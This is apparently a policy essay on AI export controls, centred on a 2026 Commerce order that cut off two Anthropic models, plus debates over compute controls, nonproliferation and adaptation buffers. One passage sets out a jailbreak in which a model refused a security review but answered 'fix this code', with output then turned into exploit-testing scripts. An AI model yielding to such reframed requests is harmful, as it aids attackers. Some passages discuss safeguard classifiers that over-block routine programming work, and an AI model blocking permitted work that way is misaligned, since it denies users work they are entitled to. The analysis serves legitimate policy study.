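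Controlling the weights does not prevent distillation, which uses a model's answers and never moves the weights file. In 2025, BIS deliberately left access to models over the internet uncontrolled. Developers can close suspicious accounts, and some show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives a copier less to learn from. But any answer useful enough to sell is also useful for training, so developers can only make distillation slower and more expensive.

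### How far weights resemble encryption software

The closest precedent for controlling weights is the American attempt to control encryption software in the 1990s. Weights and encryption software are both files that anyone can copy easily, and the rules for both treated publication differently from a private sale. Foreign developers also offered their own versions while the American controls were in force. If the comparison held completely, a control on weights would mostly burden American companies and delay everyone else by a few years at best.

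In 1995, selling encryption software abroad meant sending a copy of the program abroad. The seller of an AI model can keep the file and let foreign customers use the model over the internet. This advantage will last as long as customers are content to rent access. Some won't be, particularly governments and companies that can't let their data leave their premises or that fear losing access, as customers did under the American order of June 2026.

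Models also differ from encryption software in the hardware they need. Phil Zimmermann's encryption program ran on an ordinary personal computer in 1991, but a model the size of Kimi K3 needs about 40 H100s. If the number of chips needed for the same ability halves every year, one chip will be enough after a little more than five years. Progress may be faster, since Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models able to run on a single consumer graphics card matched the best models from less than a year earlier, at least on standard tests. The hardware barrier may therefore last between one and five years for someone who needs only one copy. It will last longer for a government or company that needs thousands of copies, because running that many depends on the total supply of chips.

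Weights also lose value faster than encryption software did. A good cipher from 1995 could still protect messages ten years later, while a stolen model falls behind the newest ones within months. The thief has to keep stealing to keep up, just as Soviet engineers had to keep copying Western chips. But a stolen model's age limits the harm only when the concern is who has the best model. If a model can help someone build a biological weapon, it can still do so after better models appear, which is why BIS worried about permanent access.

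Training a leading model is much harder to repeat than writing an encryption program, which a competent programmer could do from a published description. Only a few companies can train such a model, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of doing so multiplies by two to three and a half each year. Even so, the 2026 estimates suggest that the best open developers needed only four to seven months to catch up with a given closed model.

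Most governments and all criminal groups can't afford to train such a model, so they have to wait until someone who can train one publishes the weights. If Moonshot and its Chinese competitors stopped publishing, these governments and groups might have to wait years instead of months, but that is for the companies and Beijing to decide.

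## The June 2026 order against two Anthropic models

A company that keeps an AI model's weights on its own computers can cut off every user at once. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export control law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched them off for everyone in response. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the order as the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

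### From release to return

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations for defending computer systems. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block apparent requests for help with hacking. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release.

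On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to it. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States without permanent residence, and some of Anthropic's employees. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

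Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut down both models for all users, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Four days later he announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", in a post quoted by Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

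### What set it off

Lutnick's letter gave a legal ground for the order without the supporting facts. iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that he cited an unacceptable risk of the models reaching military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern.

Anthropic confirms that the order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read their paper at Anthropic's request before the order arrived. *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, published by iTnews, includes her account. The researchers gave the models open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws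 they had planted. Fable 5 would not check the code for security problems, but it did respond to the plainer request to "fix this code". The researchers then turned the output, by hand and in several steps, into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the night of the order, described the flaws as minor and already known. In a later account, Anthropic disclosed something the statement had left out, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But in Anthropic's tests, every other model could write the same code, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several of Anthropic's own older, weaker models. If so, the order withheld nothing that a foreign hacker couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, though, and had an obvious interest in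 the result.

The government's side comes mostly from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. According to Rozenshtein's summary of his account, a partner trusted by both sides showed that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks says officials turned to export controls only after Anthropic refused their request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said the administration had tried to get the company to pause the release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. These claims are compatible if officials changed their minds after seeing Amazon's report.

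Other reported triggers have weaker support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would neither confirm nor deny this to Congress, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. That report rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

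Anthropic and the administration were already in court. The company had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had then put it on a national security blacklist. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the June order. The dispute and his reaction make a political motive plausible but don't establish one. That month OpenAI also had to put a model through government reviews, which it called unsustainable, so officials were not worried only about Anthropic.

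### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence by letter when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd basis for an order covering all foreigners, since a Canadian programmer needed a licence as much as a Russian intelligence officer did. Officials could answer that the officer might work through a Canadian front company, but that argument would justify a worldwide licence requirement for almost anything. The second provision, in the 2018 Act, allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

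Neither provision establishes that an export took place. Someone who uses Fable 5 from Toronto sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Under the regulations, the two relevant kinds of export are sending a controlled item out of the country and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country (a deemed export). The government therefore had to show that an answer transfers some of the model's technology, or that use alone counts as a release.

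BIS's earlier positions make this difficult. In a 2016 rule, it explained that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release, because such access doesn't reveal the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS treated the remote use of software as outside its rules if no technology or source code was transferred. BIS can revise its opinions, but companies had built their businesses on these, and they were still on its website when Lutnick assumed the opposite in a private letter.

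The House also seems to have thought BIS lacked this power, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote use.

The government would probably point to distillation, the copying of a model's abilities from its answers. Anthropic had itself accused Chinese companies of this, so officials could argue that access gives away part of the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, or compiled code, which the regulations expressly exclude from deemed exports even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to something like the source. By the same reasoning, a chat shouldn't count as a release of the model just because distillation is possible.

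The distillation argument is also too broad. It would apply to every capable model on the internet, not just these two, and to a lawyer asking a few questions as much as to a company sending millions. It would support a rule against bulk copying much better than a rule against all foreign use.

Rozenshtein, who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, proposes a theory that avoids this problem by focusing on the model's answers. The 2018 Act defines technology to include information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Fable 5 generated instructions for a foreign user on how to build a controlled hacking tool, those instructions might themselves be controlled technology, and the user would certainly have received them. The entries on intrusion software already cover some know-how of this kind.

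But the order applied to the models as a whole, and most of their answers have nothing to do with hacking. Lutnick didn't say which controlled items the answers might help someone make. The Harvard Law Review adds that an answer the model has not yet written is again only potential access. Rozenshtein thinks the government would have to defend a total ban as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed. His theory is the government's strongest, but it supports a control on particular answers much better than the order Lutnick issued.

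The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who handled the weights, because weights are much closer than a model's answers to what the law means by technology. But enforcing the rule against them could have kept some of the company's researchers from fixing the safeguards, and Lutnick exempted those employees two weeks later.

Anthropic could have invoked the exemption for published software, a defence that Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But claiming to have published the model would have been hard to reconcile with the main objection, that users never received the model.

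Treasury sanctions may not be a better tool, even though those against Russia already cover some cloud services. Sanctions rest on a different statute, which protects "informational materials", and a model's answers may well qualify.

### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access* reports that the order had cut off Legion's developers in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers.

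The controls ended a week later, and Legion dropped the case, as *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July. No judge had ruled on whether access to a model is an export. Similarly, Washington loosened its encryption rules before the courts settled whether it had the authority to impose them. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres doesn't answer the question about models either, because it concerns access to chips.

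### One department's decision

When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments normally review the application. Kessler told a House committee in July that no such review had preceded the letter to Anthropic, and that an "is informed" letter did not need one. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he referred them to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). According to Anthropic, the center's researchers later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If that summary is fair, it is hard to see how their work supported the order.

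Four members of the House had already sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June, published as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They pointed out that the 2018 Act sets out an interagency process with public notice for identifying an emerging technology, and asked whether the department had followed it. They also asked whether officials had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and what would have to change for the department to lift the order.

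Review by four departments and a public comment period would be far too slow if a newly released model really could help a hostile state attack power stations. But an emergency order could still have had an expiry date and a prompt review by other agencies, which would have let the government act just as quickly and given Anthropic a way to contest the facts.

### Who lost access

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to Fortune (2026), it had 42 signatures when first reported and about 100 by 15 June, including those of security staff at Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories accepted that the models could find software flaws and write working attacks. They objected that other models could do the same, that Chinese open models were only months behind, and that the order took the best tools away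 from the people who repair software. They did not all agree on whether to regulate AI, but they wanted any controls to follow a public, scientific process.

Many of the signatories use such models at work, so they had an interest in the outcome. Moussouris made the strongest technical argument, which was that the request that got past the safeguards was an ordinary defensive one, and a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. Anthropic's remedy supports her. Its new classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming and debugging.

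A rule based on nationality was also a poor match for the danger. A jailbreak works for anyone who knows it, but under the letter an American criminal could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. A foreign spy with a stolen American identity would have been hard to exclude. The shutdown stopped both, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart by nationality.

The order cut off access more effectively than almost any earlier export control. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 worldwide in an evening, whereas the officials who investigated Phil Zimmermann over his encryption program in the 1990s could not recall the copies already abroad. But withdrawing a model doesn't take back the answers people have already received, and it has no effect on a comparable model from another company. It also requires the developer to cooperate and to be within reach of American law.

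Hoefer distinguishes between restricting a model only if it adds to what an adversary could already do and restricting any model that has a dangerous ability, whatever else is available. The best argument for the second approach is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. This is a serious argument for published weights, but it is weaker for a hosted model because the developer can switch it off once there is proof, although a bad enough attack before then would also be irreversible.

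### Allies at the end of the queue

Companies and public bodies in allied countries lost the models without notice and, as Woodward and Rogoyski stress, without any remedy under their contracts. British users lost access even though Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. American organisations were the first to regain Mythos 5, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with Washington over access for its foreign partners. In a commentary, CEPA describes Europeans as angry and Chinese competitors as gaining ground, though three weeks was too short for any lasting loss of customers to show.

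Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that access to the best models is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days, even from its allies. Europe built Galileo because it had a similar fear of losing access to GPS, but a navigation system lasts for decades, whereas a leading AI model falls behind within months. Woodward and Rogoyski think almost no country besides the United States and China can keep up, because those two control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with their neighbours and run open models on their own machines.

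An open model is the surest of these protections, because no government can withdraw a file already on someone else's computer. But many of the best open models are Chinese, and they trail the closed models on the cyber tasks that allies most wanted Mythos for. A guarantee would need to bind a government that had just reserved the right to revise its list of approved users at any time.

### Washington and the customer list

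Anthropic was already choosing Mythos customers before the order, and the second letter gave the government a say in the choice. On the same day, according to Mayer Brown, another developer announced that it would release its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, at their request. The developer called this a short-term step.

Both arrangements resemble the voluntary system that President Trump had set up by executive order on 2 June. Under it, developers can show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and agree with officials on "trusted partners" for early access. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* notes that the White House had disclaimed any mandatory licensing ten days before the letter to Anthropic. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler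 replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer that has seen a competitor's product suddenly become unavailable may not regard the system as voluntary.

To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, according to DW, which cites a letter seen by Reuters. The company has also promised officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government research. It released its next versions in September under the same division as before, with Fable 5.1 generally available and Mythos 5.1 limited to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

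Anthropic is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is right, the jailbreak in that report would have scored close to zero on the first measure. But the scale wouldn't bind the government, and when Lutnick lifted the order, his department had published no standard for when a jailbreak justifies another order.

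## Controlling inputs or controlling uses: the arguments

The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on foreigners using Fable 5 affected a few possible attackers and many more people doing ordinary work. Supporters of input controls accept restrictions on ordinary users because they doubt that a government can stop the attackers later. Their critics would rather punish misuse, strengthen defences against it and leave the technology mostly unrestricted.

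### The case for controlling inputs

Supporters of input controls argue that a few companies produce the essential input, that governments can find and count it, that nobody can build a dangerous AI model without a lot of it, and that punishing misuse comes too late for the worst harms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) applies this reasoning to compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. It points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, while a chip is a physical object that a seller can keep from a buyer.

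A few companies dominate advanced chip production, but controls give the target country a strong reason to build its own industry. The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, cites an industry estimate that Beijing is investing well over $150 billion in semiconductors from 2014 to 2030, a period that began eight years before the American chip rules. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, told the site that this might be possible for older components but not for the chips that train AI, because Chinese companies still can't build the most precise manufacturing equipment.

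Even if Rasser is right, production may not stay concentrated long enough for some plans, such as building chips that count their own operations. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such chips, and that getting enough of them into use would take another four years. Ansari thinks governments will have roughly the same total, five and a half to eight years, before manufacturing spreads.

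The claim that governments can find and count compute is strongest for large projects. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but researchers got that result in data centres where nobody was trying to fool the software. A developer could also divide a project among several cloud companies, much as money launderers divide deposits. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations, which a developer could in theory have presented as 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. Startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. The computers that trained INTELLECT-1, one of these models, exchanged results only once every 38 minutes.

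These methods are much harder to use for the largest models. A developer would have to divide a project of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 jobs of that size, and Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters as the startups' largest model. Nobody knows whether scattered computers can keep up with the leading data centres. Ansari also argues that counting devices inside chips don't have to be unbreakable. International nuclear inspectors look for evidence of tampering, and a similar standard could work for chips. A state's laboratory could open and alter a few chips, but altering thousands would be impractical. A state could still plant a weakness at the factory, however.

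Political objections may be harder to overcome than technical ones. A chip that its maker's government can switch off remotely would be a powerful tool against smuggling, but it would also give that government, usually the American one, control over other countries' data centres. Even allied governments have reason to refuse such chips after losing access to Anthropic's models without warning.

The claim that a dangerous model needs a lot of compute is true of the first such model but much less true of later ones. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. They can also add an ability to an existing model through further training, which usually takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training. Some specialised models never needed much compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report models trained with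 more than 10²⁶ operations, but set the threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Caputo (2025) warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that rules based on the size of the initial training run will miss improvements that come from letting a finished model "reason" for longer about each question.

Longer reasoning also uses chips, so it weakens a threshold on training more than it does a control on chips. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud business that 90 per cent of its AI computing went into running models, not training them. More efficient methods also help the companies with the most chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates two effects of such methods. They make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, and they improve the performance that any given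 budget buys. The biggest investor therefore tends to reach a new ability first, and others follow as the cost falls. A chip control can keep a rival from being first, but it is much worse at permanently preventing everyone else from gaining the ability.

Critics also dispute the claim that punishment comes too late. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that a government needs an unusually good reason to restrict something before it has caused harm, to burden companies and users who have done nothing wrong, or to bypass normal procedures. The June 2026 order did all three. Punishing offenders afterwards seems adequate for most crimes, including most fraud, but it is not adequate for an engineered pandemic, which no court could reverse. Sastry and colleagues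 themselves recommend compute controls only for risks that justify acting in advance, which are far fewer than the possible misuses of a capable model.

### Chips and fissile material

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, compare controlling AI to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, with advanced chips in place of fissile material. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, summarises their plan in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Governments would track chips, developers would secure the weights of dangerous models, and safeguards would make those models less useful to attackers. The aim is to keep the models away from terrorists and other malicious users indefinitely.

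The comparison between chips and uranium works best for production. Like enrichment plants, leading chip factories are rare, expensive and dependent on specialised equipment. The comparison is weaker for finished chips, which lack some of the properties that make uranium easy to control. A smuggled chip runs for years and consumes only electricity. Ordinary companies also buy advanced chips by the million, while hardly any civilian business needs weapon-grade uranium.

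Toner's main objection is that the amount of material an attacker needs can shrink over time. She imagines technical progress steadily reducing the amount of uranium needed for a bomb. At first, governments could watch the enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology has not developed this way, but AI has. Toner says a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later.

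In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan go further and argue that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, since the basic methods are well known and other states can match the best models within months. The claim is too strong when applied to developers trying to build a leading model, because those in China still depend heavily on American chips. It does fit a criminal who can wait for someone else to publish the weights.

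A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) shows how far input controls might have to go. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want to delay AI that is substantially better than people at every intellectual task, because they fear it would cause human extinction. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, which would have ruled out DeepSeek's R1, and require monitoring of those above 10²². It would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

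These limits would still weaken over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, after three years a training run at the limit could do what once took 27 times as much compute. Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict some AI research as well. They admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist. Toner says her objection to nonproliferation applies to misuse by people, not to the danger of losing control of AI, which is MIRI's main concern. But the treaty illustrates her point that permanently limiting a technology that keeps getting cheaper requires more and more supervision.

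### The case for controlling uses

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (AI as Normal Technology) that the harm in a model's answer usually depends on facts the model doesn't have. A phishing email, which tricks someone into opening a malicious link, can be an ordinary message about a work deadline. The danger is in the page behind the link, which the model had no access to when it wrote the email. A model that refused to write any such message would also refuse a great deal of normal office correspondence. An email scanner can check the link, and it works just as well if a person wrote the message.

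Defenders also need many of the same tools as attackers. Fuzzers, for example, are programs that feed software huge numbers of unexpected inputs to expose its flaws. They have for years found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan say that fuzzers nevertheless became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company has better access to its own software than an intruder does. They admit that earlier changes of this kind were painful. For a while, 15-year-olds could knock major shopping sites offline. They also expect AI to endanger schools, hospitals and power grids that have few security staff.

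Rules about use also last longer than rules about technology. A law against fraud contains no performance threshold, so nobody has to revise it when chips improve. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan describe a bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. The first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. It left chemistry teachers free to teach, and it did not become outdated when people moved from websites to social media.

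But a law on use works only if a court can reach the offender. German prosecutors could charge FinFisher's former managers because they had run the company in Germany. The same prosecutors could not arrest a hacker who works for a hostile intelligence service in its own country. Laws against misuse help even less against a rival's armed forces, the main target of the American chip controls, because the rival government decides what its own forces may do.

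Deterrence is also weak against someone who expects to die in the attack or never to be identified. And while the police may still recover stolen money after catching a thief, catching the person who caused a pandemic can't undo the deaths.

Open-weight models remove another safeguard. The provider of a closed model can look for signs of misuse and close the account. Narayanan and Kapoor count this as a possible advantage of closed models, and they want everyone who hosts a model for others, open or closed, to monitor misuse and report it. That would still miss people who run a model on their own machines. How much this gap matters depends on what an open model adds to the tools attackers already have. Narayanan and Kapoor earlier judged the added risk to be low for finding software flaws automatically and substantial for making sexual images of people without their consent. The first judgment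 predates models like Kimi K3 that can complete an entire simulated attack, so it probably needs revising.

A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it, and that it is a mistake to rule out either in advance. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Their argument is convincing about where most defences against misuse should be, but it doesn't show that safeguards inside a model are worthless, especially when they stop careless or unskilled attackers at little expense.

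### Export rules for a model's answers

A government could also try to control particular answers from a model, using the export rules that already cover technical know-how. After the June order, Alan Rozenshtein proposed a legal theory under which instructions for building a controlled item could be controlled technology even if a model wrote them. This policy is attractive because it would restrict only dangerous answers.

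Export rules would be very hard to apply to a model's answers. Suppose an engineer in São Paulo asks a model how to cast a turbine blade with internal cooling channels. Export rules generally exempt published information, so an answer from a textbook needs no licence, while one that includes a manufacturer's secret casting temperatures might. The provider often can't tell which kind of answer its model has given, because the model doesn't reliably record the source of each fact and may have derived the temperatures from other information. The provider would also need to know where the engineer was and which entry on the control list applied, and would have only a few seconds to decide.

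Filtering answers automatically would also block many harmless ones. Suppose people ask a model a million questions a day, 100 of which call for controlled technology, and a filter judges 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It would block 99 of the 100 controlled answers and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one blocked answer in a hundred would contain controlled technology. Someone who wanted the controlled information could also ask for it in pieces, none of which looked suspicious.

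Reviewing accounts afterwards is more practical. The AI as Normal Technology essay points out that hundreds of a customer's questions reveal much more to an investigator about the customer's purpose than a filter can detect from one. The provider can then close the account or inform the police. But it can't take back the answers, and if the customer runs an open-weight model at home, no provider has a record to review.

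### Buying time to adapt

Toner's own proposal combines limited early control with stronger defences. She separates two government aims that people often confuse: influencing the most advanced models at any given time, which will always need a great deal of compute, and keeping a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from criminals. Chip controls are more realistic for the first aim, because building a model with a particular ability keeps getting cheaper.

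Toner calls the time between the first appearance of a dangerous ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments and companies should use it to prepare for attackers who will soon have the same ability. They can lengthen it by delaying the public release of new models, or start preparing sooner by forecasting dangerous abilities better. When OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

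The length of the buffer depends partly on how fast costs fall. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a drop from $100 million to $1 million, which is a factor of 100, takes this many years:

log 100 / log *r*

| Cost falls each year by a factor of | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 2.0 years |
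| 16 | 1.7 years |
| 400 | 9 months |

The table covers a wide range because researchers disagree about the rate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), also from MIRI, uses a factor of about 3, taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Epoch AI looked for models that had matched an earlier model's ability with less training compute. The compute needed fell by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of about 10. Epoch had few models to compare and called this method "quite unreliable". The factors of 6 and 16 are illustrative values within that range.

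These estimates measure compute, but the cost in dollars falls faster because chips also improve. The MIRI study estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Combined with a factor of 3, this makes the cost fall by a factor of 3.9 each year and shortens the wait from 4.2 years to 3.4. But algorithmic progress may slow. In other areas of computing, better algorithms have often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years, and some areas have stagnated.

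A control that makes chips more expensive adds little delay. If costs fall by a factor of *r* each year, doubling the price of compute, as smugglers sometimes do, delays a buyer with a fixed budget by log 2 / log *r* years. That is between seven and eight months if *r* is 3, and three months if *r* is 16. A control that limits how many chips a buyer can get at any price may cause a much longer delay, at least for large projects.

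This calculation applies only to someone who has to train a model. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with the dangerous ability, the buffer ends for anyone with enough chips to run it. Open models were about four to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks in 2026, so whether companies like Moonshot publish their weights probably matters more for hacking than the falling cost of training.

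Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that limiting who has AI becomes less feasible as more companies develop it, and that such limits block useful work along with harmful work. They conclude that governments should also try to reduce the harm an AI ability would do once it has spread.

A buffer's usefulness depends on what people do with the time. Controls on centrifuge parts gained time for a political solution in Pakistan, but none came. Toner doesn't promise that adaptation will work, and she is pessimistic about society's chances if AI improves very fast and several new threats arrive within a few years. She still prefers adaptation to permanent denial, which she expects to fail and to threaten civil liberties.

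### Checks near the point of harm

Governments can try to prevent a biological attack without controlling AI models, because someone making a biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Each of these gives others a chance to intervene. For example, laboratories often order DNA from specialised companies. Before shipping an order, a company can compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. These checks work the same way whether the customer got the design from an AI model or a textbook.

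DNA screening is an output control on AI, because it applies whatever model the customer used, but it is also an input control on biological weapons. It therefore has some of the weaknesses of input controls. A customer can look for a company that doesn't screen, or split a suspicious sequence among several orders. A new design may not resemble anything on the company's list. Biden's executive order on AI included screening rules, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

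Kapoor and Narayanan would add better tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to use AI to make dangerous compounds and report which checks failed. Toner suggests vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better detection of outbreaks. She says she isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these only as examples. Such measures would also help against natural diseases, so they would have some value even if no terrorist ever used AI.

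In computer security, the nearest equivalent is fixing software flaws before attackers exploit them. Once a hospital installs a fix, no attacker can exploit that flaw, whatever model they use. Companies already pay outsiders to report flaws, through bug bounties, and Kapoor and Narayanan want to extend these beyond technology companies' products. They also want schools, hospitals and power companies to use AI to test their own systems. Advanced models could therefore help defenders during the buffer, which is a reason to give defenders access before the general public, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

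However, someone must install the repair after a flaw is found. The export rules that required weak encryption in the 1990s were changed, but fifteen years later many servers still accepted it. Even a four-year buffer might therefore be too short for organisations that rarely update their equipment, and a four-month one certainly would be.

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect this work because it requires laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas one department can send an order to one company. This explanation is plausible, but it also counts against their proposal, because a defence that depends on thousands of local authorities and hospitals may be as hard to achieve as a reliable export control. They still prefer spreading defences across society, because a control on AI models relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made models cheaper to train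 could undermine it.

### Lewis, Reinsch and the argument for delay

In his CEPA article, James Lewis argues that technology has spread so widely over the past thirty years that the United States can no longer use export controls to keep rivals from improving their forces in important ways. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products worse, but he thinks the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage or make up for the damage to American companies.

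Two of his examples bear on this choice. He says that after the Soviet Union bought machine tools for its submarine propellers, tighter American controls drove American toolmakers out of business. But he gives no figures, and those companies were also losing customers to Japanese competitors. His other example is closer to the AI models that companies offer over the internet. American companies sold satellite pictures instead of satellites, which gave Washington more control over access. Foreign companies then built small satellites whose pictures were good enough for many buyers.

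William Reinsch criticizes both sides in his CSIS column. Strict controls deprive American companies of revenue for research and encourage customers to find other suppliers. Loose controls let the technology reach China and Russia through careless sellers or smugglers. Reinsch thinks leaks did less harm when the United States had no hostile competitor close behind it, but can matter a great deal in AI. He compares the competition to a marathon, which a runner can win by running faster or by tripping the other runner, and concludes that running faster has always been the better choice.

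The best answer to both men is that a control can be worth having even if it leaks and eventually fails. James Sanders of CNAS told The Cipher Brief that the chip controls still work because they impose a large cost on Chinese AI developers that American ones don't pay. He expects China to build its own AI chip industry in the end, but doesn't think the United States should supply its competitor in the meantime. Rasser says the aim should be to make evasion costly, risky and small in scale, and to use the time to extend the American lead and strengthen supply chains with allies.

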